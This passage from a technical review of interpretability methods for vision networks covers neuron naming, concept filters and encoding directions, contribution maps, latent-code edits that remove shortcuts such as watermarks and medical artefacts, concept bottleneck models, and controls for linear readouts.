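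Without masks, however, concepts that occur together become a bigger problem. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that detects cartons. If its strongest images show cats sitting in cartons, a captioning model is likely to label the neuron "cat". Similarly, a neuron that detects spiderwebs can be named "spider".

They address this by adding contrasting images. For each strongly activating image, they use CLIP to find the most similar image among those where the neuron's activation is below average. For a cat in a carton, this might be a cat on a sofa. They then show a vision-language model both sets and ask what appears in the first but not in the second.

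The same idea helps to choose among candidate names. Let p be CLIP's code for a strongly activating image and n its code for the contrasting image, both of length 1. The method replaces p with

p − γ(p·n)n

where γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the shared content to remove. Suppose that CLIP represents "carton" as (1, 0) and "cat" as (0, 1), that the cat in the carton has the code (0.6, 0.8), and that the cat on the sofa has the code (0, 1). The inner products with the two names are 0.6 for "carton" and 0.8 for "cat", so "cat" wins. With γ = 1, the code becomes (0.6, 0), and "carton" wins. The method averages the adjusted codes over many pairs of images, with more weight on those that activate the neuron strongly, before comparing them with the names.

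This resembles how a filter cancels a distractor and has a similar weakness. If the codes for cartons and cats overlap, subtracting the cat code also removes part of the carton code, which is why Bouanani and colleagues keep γ adjustable. The method also needs suitable images. If every cat in a collection sits in a carton, no contrasting image can separate the two.

Bouanani and colleagues report that their method gives more specific and accurate names than earlier methods, both for ordinary photographs and for a network that classifies skin lesions. But some neurons may have no good short name. In tests of FALCON, an earlier method that also used contrasting images, only about 20% of neurons met its criteria for being explainable.

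*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches for a neuron's name by trial and error. It starts from ten ImageNet class names, five that score well for the neuron and five random ones. A language model uses the scores to propose a new name, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the name's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader term that covers the best names so far. In one case, the search began with "pool table", moved to "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more strongly, and then produced "physical exercise". On average, about a quarter of the names found this way were missing from the predefined lists.

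Both studies concern neurons or SAE units, but their methods need only images and activations, so researchers could apply them to any filter's readings.

### Checking names without annotations

Bouanani and colleagues check a name in three ways:

- They generate pictures from the name and divide the neuron's average activation on them by its maximum on real images.
- They measure how well the activation separates these generated pictures from random images. The score is the AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.
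- They take real images and correlate the activation with the similarity between image and name, as judged by SigLIP, another image-text model.

The first two checks start from the name, so they test whether the named thing activates the neuron, but not what else does. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars could get a nearly perfect AUC with the name "cat", and so could a bird detector with the name "owl". The third check uses ordinary images, where activations on cars would lower the correlation with "cat".

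On 100 neurons of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, Zaigrajew and colleagues obtained an average AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.77 for Describe-and-Dissect. But the correlation on real images was only 0.06 for their method and 0.04 for the other two, and it didn't exceed about 0.08 for any of the networks tested. On the two networks trained to classify scenes, Describe-and-Dissect had the highest correlation, although its AUC was lower.

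The AUC favours the method of Zaigrajew and colleagues because that method selects names by how strongly generated pictures activate the neuron, which is nearly what the benchmark measures. The low correlations are harder to interpret. Most images contain nothing related to a given name, so small variations in SigLIP's similarity scores may hide a real relationship. It's also possible that even the best short name describes only a neuron's strongest activations and little of its behaviour on ordinary images.

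### Filters that come with a name

One recent method avoids separate naming by deriving the filter from a word. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, work with models in which an image encoder passes its codes to a language model. They ask the model a question such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?" and approximate its calculation by a linear function of the image codes. Let J be the matrix of that function, averaged over some example images, and let u be the vector that the language model uses to score a word as its answer. The filter for the word is then

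w = Jᵀu

and its reading is w·(x − x₀), where x is the average code of the object's patches and x₀ is the average over the example images. Replacing u with another word's vector gives another named filter, without any labels.

With 16 examples and four colours to choose from, the derived filters picked the right colour 72.5% of the time, against 55.0% for classifiers trained on labels. The full model, answering directly, was right 90.0% of the time. For object names, the trained classifiers did better, at 86.8% against 78.7% for the derived filters. The derived filters could also recognise colours missing from the examples, with 51.2% accuracy, whereas a trained classifier has no filter for those colours.

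These names can be wrong too. When the question was about colour, the linear approximation sometimes produced "taxi" instead of "yellow". De Senneville and colleagues therefore restrict the names to the 200 words to which the model gives the highest probability as answers to the question in general. The method also needs an encoder connected to a language model, so it can't name the filters of a network like ResNet18, which outputs only class scores.

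## From readings to explanations and corrections of predictions

With a filter and an encoding direction for the same concept, researchers can calculate how much the concept adds to a class score in each patch. They can also change the amount of the concept and see what the network then predicts.

### The contribution of a concept in one patch

In a network that ends like ResNet18, the class score is the average of g·x over all patches, plus a constant, where g is the weight vector of the class. Compare a patch embedding x with a baseline embedding x₀ that has the same distractors but different latent factors, α′ instead of α. The distractors and the shared bias cancel, which leaves

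g·x − g·x₀ = (g·s₁)(α₁ − α₁′) + … + (g·s_I)(α_I − α_I′)

An exact filter measures each of these differences, since its offset cancels too. The contribution of concept i in this patch is therefore

(g·sᵢ) × (wᵢ·x − wᵢ·x₀)

The first factor is how much one unit of the concept adds to the class score, which is the same for every image. The second is how much more of the concept the patch contains than the baseline does. Doumanoglou and colleagues call a map of these products over the grid a concept contribution map.

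For example, suppose "boat" has the encoding direction (1, 0) and the exact filter (1, −0.75), and "tree" has the encoding direction (0.6, 0.8) and the exact filter (0, 1.25). The weight vector for "harbour" is g = (2, −2.75), so one unit of boat adds 2 to the harbour score and one unit of tree subtracts 1. The image has two patches, and the baseline contains 1 unit of boat and 2 of tree.

| | Boat | Tree |
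|---|---|---|
| Effect of one unit on the score | 2 | −1 |
| Amount in the baseline | 1 | 2 |
| Amount in patch A | 4 | 0 |
| Contribution in patch A | 2 × 3 = 6 | −1 × −2 = 2 |
| Amount in patch B | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution in patch B | 2 × −1 = −2 | −1 × −1 = 1 |
| Average contribution | 2 | 1.5 |

The contributions add up to 3.5. The embeddings give the same result, since the patches (4, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have scores of 8 and −1, which average 3.5, and the baseline (2.2, 1.6) has a score of 0. Trees count against the harbour class, so having fewer of them than the baseline raises the score by 1.5. The contribution map for "tree" is therefore brightest in patch A, which contains no tree.

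### Explaining a baseball field

The contributions depend on the baseline. Doumanoglou and colleagues compute their baseline with the constrained shift from Uncertainty Region Alignment, which puts every detector at its threshold and should make the network's prediction uncertain. The ReLU that follows moves some embeddings off the thresholds, so the method also calculates the baseline's concept contributions and subtracts them.

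Learned filters also respond slightly to other concepts. Suppose the boat filter's reading rises by 0.2 for every unit of tree, and a patch's readings are 0.5 above the boat threshold and 5 above the tree threshold. Trees account for 1 of the boat reading, so the corrected reading is 0.5 below the boat threshold. Doumanoglou and colleagues add a correction term for such errors, which can reverse the sign of a contribution, as in this example.

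Decoding Directions applies the method, with 512 pairs of directions, to a photograph that ResNet18 correctly classified as a baseball field. The class score was 19.7, and the baseline's score was 0.0003. The concept contributions, including the correction, explained all but 0.28 of the difference. The largest positive contributions came from the batter's box and the baseball stadium, and from the absence of a train and of a forest road.

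The correction reversed the sign for at least eight concepts, including sky, wall, airplane and train. For most of these, the image and the baseline had nearly the same contribution, so a small error was enough to flip it. But train is also on the list of largest contributions, which suggests that its high rank comes mainly from the correction. The batter's box and the stadium kept their signs, so the explanation is more reliable for them.

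Any 512 independent directions in a 512-dimensional space can account for the whole difference between two embeddings, whether or not the directions mean anything to a person, so a small residual isn't evidence that the method has found the right concepts. The quality of the explanation depends on how well each filter matches its name and how well each signal vector matches the true encoding direction.

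### Editing the latent code

To test what would happen if a patch contained a different amount of a concept, a researcher can change its embedding to

x′ = x + (t − w·x)s

where t is the target reading. Since w·s = 1, the new reading is exactly t. The target can be the average reading of patches with or without the concept, or an extreme value from a collection.

In the boat and tree example, the patch (5, 4) contains 2 units of boat and 5 of tree. Setting the boat reading to 0 gives (5, 4) − 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 4), which still contains 5 units of tree.

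Doumanoglou and colleagues edited the code of a photograph that ResNet18 classified as a driveway with 69% confidence. Their detectors located the road and the building. In each of two experiments, they removed one concept from the patches where it appeared, then added another in its place. They took their target readings from the extreme bottom and top of the range in Broden.

| Edit | Prediction after removal | Prediction after addition |
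|---|---|---|
| Road replaced with building | Driveway, 30.5% | Outdoor apartment building, 22% |
| Building replaced with airplane | Driveway, 70.4% | Runway, 57% |

Both new predictions are what a person might expect. In the intermediate steps, removing the road more than halved the confidence in "driveway", while removing the building hardly changed it. But this is one photograph, and such extreme targets may produce codes that no real photograph would. The rest of the network may therefore respond differently to the edited code than it would to a real picture of an airplane beside a road.

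### Removing a watermark

Doumanoglou and colleagues used images of chess pieces to test whether the same kind of edit can correct a network that has learned a shortcut. Their 210 images, each 85 by 85 pixels, showed 67 bishops, 71 knights and 72 rooks. They put 70% of the images in the training set and printed the word "rook" in the top left corner of half the rook images in that set. The network had five convolutional layers, and its last grid had 2 by 2 positions with 16 channels.

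The network classified 93% of the clean test images correctly. When the researchers added the watermark to all of them, it classified every image as a rook, and accuracy fell to 34%.

They then learned six pairs of directions from the training images without labels. One detector found the watermark with an IoU of 0.85. Its signal vector had a cosine of 0.99 with the pattern calculated from watermark labels, so the unsupervised method found almost the same encoding direction as the supervised one.

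To correct the network, they changed each patch embedding to

x′ = ReLU(x − mkŝ), where m = σ(w·x − b)

The factor m is the detector's output, close to 1 where it finds the watermark and close to 0 elsewhere. The value of k was chosen so that a full subtraction would lower the reading to the average for patches without the watermark. The filter determines where and how much to subtract, and the signal vector determines the direction. The network's weights stayed the same.

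| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Watermarked | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Both together | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The correction was incomplete. The network still classified 30% of the watermarked bishops as rooks, and it now recognised only 73% of the watermarked rooks. One possible reason is that each of the four grid positions covers a large part of the image, so a patch embedding with the watermark also encodes part of the chess piece.

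The choice of direction mattered, since subtracting the filter instead of the signal vector did not improve accuracy on watermarked images. Of ten random directions, nine made no difference and one raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. These comparisons somewhat favour the signal vector because they used the same k, which brings the reading to its target only if the subtracted vector has an inner product of 1 with the filter.

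The test set had only about 63 images, so the 31-point gain is roughly 20 images. That is too many to be chance, but the experiment covers one small network and one artificial shortcut. The researchers also knew about the watermark when they chose six pairs of directions. A researcher who didn't suspect a watermark would have had to notice it among the detectors' maps.

### Testing influence over many images

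A contribution map explains one prediction. To measure whether a concept influences a class in general, Doumanoglou and colleagues use RCAV, a test that Pfau and colleagues introduced in 2020. It shifts every patch embedding of an image by a fixed step along the concept's direction, runs the rest of the network, and records whether the probability of the class rises or falls. Pfau and colleagues used the filter as this direction, but Doumanoglou and colleagues use the signal vector.

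If the probability rises for 80% of the images and falls for 20%, the sensitivity score is 0.6. The score is 1 if the probability always rises, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if it rises and falls equally often. For the chess watermark, the score was 1 for rooks and −1 for bishops and knights.

To test whether a concept's score could be due to chance, *Decoding Directions* shuffles the detector's yes-or-no answers among the patches 100 times. Each time, it trains a new classifier on the shuffled answers and computes a signal vector from the classifier's readings. A concept counts as significant for a class only if its score is more extreme than the vectors from shuffled answers would produce, after an adjustment for the large number of concepts and classes.

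Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared whole sets of directions by their average influence, the mean absolute score over all concepts and classes. The table shows the results for the variant that constrains shifts to the signal vectors, with as many directions as channels.

| Network | Learned directions | Single neurons | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
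| Inception-v3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ResNet50 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| VGG16 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

PCA's detectors matched annotated concepts worst, with a precision between 0.15 and 0.29, yet in four of the five networks its directions had the highest average influence or tied for the highest. In the fifth, VGG16, the learned directions had the most influence. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that less interpretable directions mix several concepts and so affect many classes, while a direction for a single concept affects only a few.

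The way the average is calculated supports this explanation. A direction that always raised the probability of 10 of ResNet18's 365 classes, and had no consistent effect on the others, would score only about 0.03. The score also ignores the size of each change, so a direction that shifts every class slightly but consistently scores 1. A direction can therefore have a low average and still strongly affect the classes where its concept matters. The differences are tiny in two of the networks, and only ResNet18 shows a clear gap between the learned directions and both alternatives.

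The orthogonality loss greatly increased the number of directions that significantly affect at least one class, although it made little difference when the researchers compared signal vectors with image changes. On EfficientNet, with 1,120 pairs, 107 directions had a significant effect when training used the unconstrained alignment loss. Adding the orthogonality loss raised the number to 668, and also switching to the constrained alignment loss raised it only to 673. On ResNet50, the orthogonality loss raised the count from 393 to 1,676 of 1,792.

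In another comparison on ResNet18, Doumanoglou and colleagues computed patterns from Broden's labels for the names their detectors had received. In 34% of the combinations of name and class, the pattern had more influence than every signal vector with that name. They conclude that patterns are less influential than signal vectors. But a combination was excluded from the 34% if even one signal vector matched or exceeded the pattern's influence, so the figure doesn't show that a typical signal vector has more influence than the pattern.

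Besides misleading names, Doumanoglou and colleagues give two possible reasons why some influential concepts seemed irrelevant to the class. The concepts' effect may be consistent but very small, or the network may rely on the wrong things. The second reason is plausible because ResNet18 classified only 57% of its test images correctly, and ResNet50 only 28%.

### Artefacts in medical images

Medical image collections contain many accidental shortcuts, such as rulers beside skin lesions and pacemakers in chest X-rays. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) use filters to find them. They start with a few images known to contain an artefact, train a filter, and rank all other images by its reading. A person then checks the highest-ranked images and corrects their labels, and the researchers retrain the filter. Among images without a "ruler" or "pacemaker" label,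 those with the highest 1% of readings did contain the artefact.

The vector for an artefact shouldn't also encode the disease that tends to accompany it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) therefore advises training the classifier only on images from one class. If all the images show melanoma, for example, melanoma can't be part of the difference between those with a ruler and those without.

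Researchers can stop a network from using the artefact by removing its direction from the code of every image, or only from the codes of images in which a filter detects it. Pahde and colleagues compared the two methods on a ResNet50 for each of three image collections, into which they had inserted artificial artefacts. The table shows accuracy on clean images.

| Images and artefact | Removed from every image | Removed only where detected |
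|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, dark circle | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Endoscopy, timestamp | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays, brightness | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Removing the direction from every image does more damage than removing it selectively, because the artefact's vector overlaps with directions the network needs. The selective method uses a reading to leave most clean images unchanged, which limits the damage. But its accuracy was still only 0.60 on skin images with the dark circle.

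*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) also reduces the damage, by adjusting the vectors of different concepts until they are closer to perpendicular. Subtracting the original timestamp vector worked slightly better than subtracting the adjusted one on images with timestamps, but it considerably lowered accuracy on images without them. With the adjusted vector, the network did well on both.

Other medical applications use the readings of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) finds similar images by comparing their most active units, and a vision-language model describes what each unit detects. *SCALE* (2026) edits the codes of cancer tissue slides to see how a prediction would change. It moves the code towards the average SAE code of the ten image tiles that most activate a unit, rather than increasing that unit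 alone, because the appearance of tissue may depend on several units together.

### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, one layer computes a reading for each concept, and a second layer predicts the class from the readings alone. This second layer replaces the network's final layer and has to learn how concepts relate to classes. The method of Doumanoglou and colleagues explains an existing network without training new layers.

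A user can correct a prediction by overwriting a wrong reading, without using an encoding direction. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), accuracy rose steadily as the researchers replaced more groups of predicted concepts with the true values. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a simpler intervention that raises the readings of all concepts labelled as present. It increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on a collection of bird photographs. In a control where the concepts were not matched to the image, accuracy was 81.1% and 53.5% respectively, so the gains depended on raising the right readings.

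Corrections don't always help. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested bottleneck models on artificial images of robots and found that corrections could lower accuracy when the list of concepts came from an automated method. In one type of model, a correction replaces a concept's code with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". If the model's detector can't recognise the concept, the two vectors are nearly identical, so the correction has almost no effect.

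A more basic problem is that the concept names may not matter to the prediction. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that many recent bottlenecks use two linear layers, computing the readings as W_c x and the class scores as W_f W_c x. The product W_f W_c is a single matrix, so the model can act as an ordinary linear classifier. When they replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes was still above 85%. A user could break down each prediction into exact contributions from these strings, but the explanation would be meaningless.

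Tapli and colleagues compute the readings with two linear layers and a ReLU between them, which prevents the whole model from collapsing into one matrix. Accuracy then depends on whether the concepts suit the images, but each reading is no longer a single inner product with the image code.

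## What a successful reading shows about the network

Suppose that a filter finds boats in new photographs almost without error. A researcher might draw any of three conclusions from this:

- The concept is readable: a weighted sum of the numbers in a patch embedding gives the amount of boat.
- The network represents the concept along one direction: the embedding moves the same way whenever the amount of boat changes.
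- The network uses the concept: its output depends on this information.

The filter's accuracy supports only the first conclusion.

### A readable code without a single direction

A filter can read a concept exactly even when no single direction encodes it. Suppose each patch embedding is (α, α², β), where α is the concept's latent factor, between −1 and 1, and β is unrelated to it. The filter (1, 0, 0) reads α exactly. But with β fixed, the embedding moves by (1, −1, 0) when α rises from −1 to 0, and by (1, 1, 0) when α rises from 0 to 1. These two steps are at right angles, so no single encoding direction describes both.

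The covariance formula for patterns wouldn't reveal the problem. If α varies evenly around zero, the formula returns (1, 0, 0), the average of the two steps. Moving a patch with α = 0 along that vector gives (1, 0, β), which no image produces, because an image with α = 1 has the embedding (1, 1, β).

Now let the class score equal the third number. The filter still reads α perfectly, but the score ignores it.

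By contrast, Lee and colleagues count a feature as linearly represented if some linear readout predicts it within a stated error on a stated dataset, which is the first claim above. They treat the network's use of the feature as a separate claim, which requires showing that changing the code as if the feature had changed produces the matching change in the output. Researchers who argue about whether a concept is "represented" may therefore disagree only about what the word means.

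### How much of the code the concept accounts for

Kutluozen and colleagues ask for more than a good readout. Their starting point is a result about random features, which are functions of the image with random, untrained weights. A weighted sum of enough random features can approximate almost any smooth function of the image, and a linear readout is such a sum. To read k latent factors with a squared error of at most ε, except with probability δ, it is enough to have

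kK²R² / (εδ)

features, where K limits the size of each feature and R measures how complicated the factors are as functions of the image. Halving the permitted error doubles this number. With a wide enough layer, a linear readout can therefore succeed even if the network has learned nothing.

Their stricter standard is a "linear world model". Write the code as

x = Az + μ + r

where z lists the latent factors, μ is a constant and r is the remainder, which is uncorrelated with the factors. The network has a linear world model of these factors if r varies little compared with Az, so that the factors account for most of the variation in the code. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests.

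Reverse predictivity predicts the code from the factors, instead of the factors from the code, and measures the share of the code's variance that the prediction explains. Suppose 12 of the 768 numbers in a code each hold one factor, and the other 756 vary by the same amount but independently of the factors. Filters can read all 12 factors exactly, but the factors explain only 12/768, or 1.6%, of the variance. Twelve factors can explain variance along at most 12 directions, so "Decoding Directions" also compares the result with a ceiling, the share of variance in the 12 directions along which the code varies most.

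Spectral concentration rescales those leading directions to equal variance and measures how much of their variation is linear in the factors. The third test trains a readout on images in one style and applies it to images in another.

In a simulation with two latent factors and 1,024 features, a random network and two trained ones all allowed perfect readouts. The factors explained about 20% of the variance in the random network, 78% in a network trained to report them, and 99% in one trained the same way but with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Reading a factor from a low-variance direction requires large weights, so the penalty probably pushes the factors into higher-variance directions.

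To test trained vision models, the researchers drew cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, whose positions gave 12 factors. The table shows how well a linear readout recovered the positions from whole-image codes. An R² of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than always guessing the average.

| Code | R² of readout | Variance explained by positions | Share of ceiling |
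|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, trained | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| DINOv3, untrained | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, trained | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| CLIP, untrained | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, trained | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Raw pixels (32 by 32) | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

For the two transformers, training changed the explained variance far more than the readout. The best readout came from the pixels alone, without any network, probably because each figure moved within its own lane. The pixels also came closer to their ceiling than trained DINOv3 did. A high score on reverse predictivity therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything. Kutluozen and colleagues use their tests only to rule out a linear world model. They exclude ResNet-50 from their main counts because its untrained version has uncalibrated normalisation layers.

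On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, the trained models reached 28 to 36% of the ceiling, compared with 7 to 11% for untrained ones. From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, readouts of the cartoon positions improved (R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91), but the share of the models' variance that the positions explained fell from 0.26 to 0.17. In the third test, on DINOv3's averaged patch embeddings, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, compared with a fall from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained network.

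These results count against the idea that a few chosen factors organise the whole code. They are weaker evidence about any single filter, because in a layer that encodes hundreds of concepts, each concept could have its own fixed direction and still explain less than 1% of the variance.

### Readings of things the network ignores

A network can carry information through several layers and then discard it. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained VGG16 networks to classify skin lesions and inserted a microscope-lens artefact into some of the photographs. One network was trained without the artefact, so it couldn't have learned to rely on it. When test images contained the artefact, it was present in the early layers' codes but had faded by the last few layers. In a network trained with the artefact on 40% of melanoma images, it persisted to the output.

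Linear classifiers falsely flagged the artefact in the last two layers of the clean network. The importance they gave it rose as the researchers added it to more of the melanoma images in the test collection, reaching 12% of the total over 18 artefacts and classes. This is probably because the network encodes melanoma, which predicts the artefact in such a collection. Pattern-based vectors also gave false alarms. ICON, the researchers' own method, gave the artefact less than 1%. It divides a layer's variance among all concepts and classes at once and assigns shared variance to the strongest contributor.

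A filter can also fail a test of use when the network does use the concept. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens with least-squares readouts. Along each principal component of the code, the readout's weight is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the penalty and n the number of examples. Take one component with variance 4 and covariance 1, and another with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the filter points almost entirely along a component that hardly varies. With λ/n = 0.1, they become 0.24 and 0.01.

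The researchers tested both kinds of readout on people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B. They took the model's codes for two people, copied the component along the readout's direction from one to the other, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. With the unpenalised readout, the error was 13.7, the same as without any change. With a well-chosen penalty, it was 7.1. Testing on new examples also showed that the unpenalised readout was bad here, but the same test failed in a small transformer. There, the unpenalised readout was about ten times more accurate on new examples and still had almost no effect on the output.

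This is partly due to the difference between filters and encoding directions. Emneby and colleagues moved the code along the readout's weights. As the penalty grows, those weights approach the code's covariance with the target, which is the direction of the pattern. A failed intervention along a filter is therefore poor evidence that the network ignores the concept.

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split within one classifier for truthfulness in a language model. Removing features that both the classifier and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the classifier relied on and 1% for random features.

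### Controls for a careful study

Several cheap checks help to show what a successful reading is due to.

A classifier can memorise its examples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that language researchers test for this with control tasks, which give each word a random label and train the same classifier on those labels. If the classifier does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy reveals little about the code. With images, a researcher could randomly label whole object categories "yes" or "no", so that boats and lamps are "yes" and dogs are "no".

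**Untrained networks and pixels.** If an untrained copy of the network gives equally good readings, training didn't produce them. For a fair comparison, the penalty has to be chosen separately for each network, because untrained codes vary much less and the same penalty restricts their readouts more. With the same penalty for both, untrained DINOv3 reached an R² of 0.33 on the cartoon positions. Choosing the penalty separately raised this to 0.66. Raw pixels are a useful second baseline for simple properties such as position and colour.

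New images from the same collection share its accidental regularities, so a stronger test leaves out part of a factor's range, or certain combinations of factors, during training. Kutluozen and colleagues did this with drawings of a single face. For face sizes outside the training range, trained DINOv3 gave an R² of 0.96 and the untrained network gave 0.20. For skin hues outside the range, both did worse than guessing the average.

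Rane and colleagues kept the network the same and varied how often an artefact appeared with melanoma. If a concept's score changes with how often the concept appears in the test collection, the score partly measures the collection.

None of these controls tests whether the network uses the direction a readout finds. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many readouts with different directions can reach the same accuracy, so researchers have to intervene to find out which direction the network uses, if any.

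### The same concept in different kinds of picture

*Do vision models know that three is three?* tests the second claim almost directly. It examines whether 46 image encoders represent a change of concept by the same direction across "visual regimes", such as dots, raised fingers and handwritten digits, which look very different even when they show the same number.

To study the change from 2 to 3 in handwritten digits, the researchers paired each code of a 2 with a similar code of a 3 and subtracted one from the other. They measured the cosine between each difference and the average of the others. To compare regimes, they took the average difference from one regime and measured its cosine with the differences in another. They counted a test as a success if the cosines were clearly higher than those for random pairs of images.

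| Change | Successes within a regime | Successes across regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| 2 to 3 | 100% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All ten concepts | 99.1% | 52.2% |

Directions carried over best where the visual cues for a concept stay similar. A horse has much the same shape in a sketch as in a photograph, while a wet street and a wet dog share fewer cues.

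The encoders differed greatly on the change from 2 to 3. A transformer trained on class labels failed in 8 of 12 pairs of regimes, DINOv3 in 6 and CLIP in none. For every concept, encoders with more consistent directions within regimes also had more consistent directions across regimes. The researchers think modern encoders are moving towards shared directions. But DINOv3 is newer than CLIP, so training on captions, which use the word "three" for both fingers and digits, may matter more than how recent the encoder is.

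These tests set a modest standard for success. CLIP's cosines for the change from 2 to 3 were between 0.51 and 0.74 within regimes but only 0.08 to 0.29 across them, so the average direction from one regime matched individual differences in another only weakly. The average directions may agree better than these figures suggest, because individual differences are noisy. Seven of the concepts had just 30 images per class and regime, and such small samples can make weak agreement hard to detect.

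Fragmentation means that a filter that works well on one dataset may not respond to another at all. Suppose a network encodes "three" along (1, 0) for fingers and along (0, 1) for digits. A filter trained on fingers might be (1, 0), which doesn't respond to digits, but the filter (1, 1) reads both. Training on both kinds of example can therefore produce a working filter even when the encoding directions are orthogonal.

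Transferring a filter's threshold to a new regime is a separate problem from transferring its direction. When Kutluozen and colleagues used a direction from one regime as a detector in another, they first centred the codes on the average of ten labelled images from the new regime. In the cartoon scenes, readouts carried over to the other style without rescaling had an R² of −58.8, far worse than guessing the average. After they rescaled the predictions on half of the new images, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. Anyone moving a filter from photographs to drawings or X-rays should label a small sample of the new images and check whether the readings rank them correctly. If so, refitting the scale and the threshold may be enough; otherwise, the new images need their own filter.

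### Concepts that need more than one filter

Some concepts have no single direction even within one regime. Hue is circular, so going from red through yellow, green and blue leads back to red. If a network encodes the hue angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ), the filter (1, 0) returns 0.5 for both yellow (60 degrees) and magenta (300 degrees). A second filter, (0, 1), distinguishes them, and the two readings together determine the angle. This is why linear predictions of skin hue in the face drawings went wrong at both ends of the scale.

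*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes rippled curves, on which two values have similar codes when they are close together, opposed codes when they are further apart, and similar codes again when they are further apart still. A filter for one value on such a curve also responds to some distant values. Researchers have found such ripples in the curve-detecting features of InceptionV1, an older image classifier.

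In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) look for multidimensional concepts with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that groups its directions into blocks and keeps the few blocks with the largest overall activation. The length of a block's activation vector shows whether the concept is present, and the vector's direction shows which version of it. For hue, the length would be the same for every colour.

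On artificial data made from circles, spheres and other known shapes, the blocks recovered 93 to 97% of each shape's variance, while an ordinary TopK autoencoder recovered about 53%. In trained networks, the concepts typically had two to four dimensions. InceptionV1's curve detectors, which earlier work had described as separate neurons for separate orientations, turned out to read different parts of one continuous curve. In DINOv3, the method found similar structures for lighting and shadows.

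A reading can also fail when a concept depends on a combination of numbers. If a concept is present when exactly one of two numbers is high, its positive codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its negative codes are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no flat boundary separates the two groups. A related problem occurs when a whole-image code must represent two objects' properties separately. When a drawing contained two faces, the R² for each property stayed below about 0.45, even in the trained network. Patch embeddings reduce this problem if the objects are in different patches.

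*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also identifies features in vision transformers that respond to where a patch lies in the image. A "sky" filter trained on ordinary photographs could therefore be partly detecting that a patch is near the top. Testing it on upside-down photographs would help show whether it is, although unusual images can also disrupt the network in other ways.

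### What linear readings miss in early layers

A failed reading doesn't prove that the information is absent. In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) studied models that pass image patches to a language model. They took one patch's code from an intermediate layer of the language model and sent it through the remaining layers, but blocked all information from other positions, so the remaining layers acted as a nonlinear readout of that code alone. They then checked whether the correct word was among the model's ten highest-scoring words.

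In Qwen3-VL-8B, this method found the right word in 54.7% of cases, averaged over layers and five tasks. Logit Lens, which applies the model's final vocabulary scores directly to the intermediate code, found it in 21.1%. For the colours of simple objects, the figures were 59.3% and 14.6%. With this method, the correct word first appeared on average about 31% of the way through the layers, compared with 68% for Logit Lens.

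The linear methods in this comparison use the model's vocabulary or an average of its later computation. The researchers didn't train a filter for each concept and layer, and such a filter might have found many of the colours. They hypothesise that early layers store visual concepts in a form not yet tied to words.

Success with a nonlinear readout also shows less about the network. A photograph's pixels already contain all the information the network can extract from it, so a powerful enough decoder could recover the concept directly from them. The later layers may compute "red" from the early code, rather than read a representation of it that is already there.

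### The case for linear readings

A linear readout can do little computation of its own, so when it succeeds, the code must already contain the concept in an accessible form. Lee and colleagues distinguish between information being present and being linearly accessible, and a linear readout tests whether it is accessible. The network's next layer also begins with inner products, so accessibility affects how easily that layer can use the information. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) offers a theory of why the architecture of language models makes linear readings succeed.

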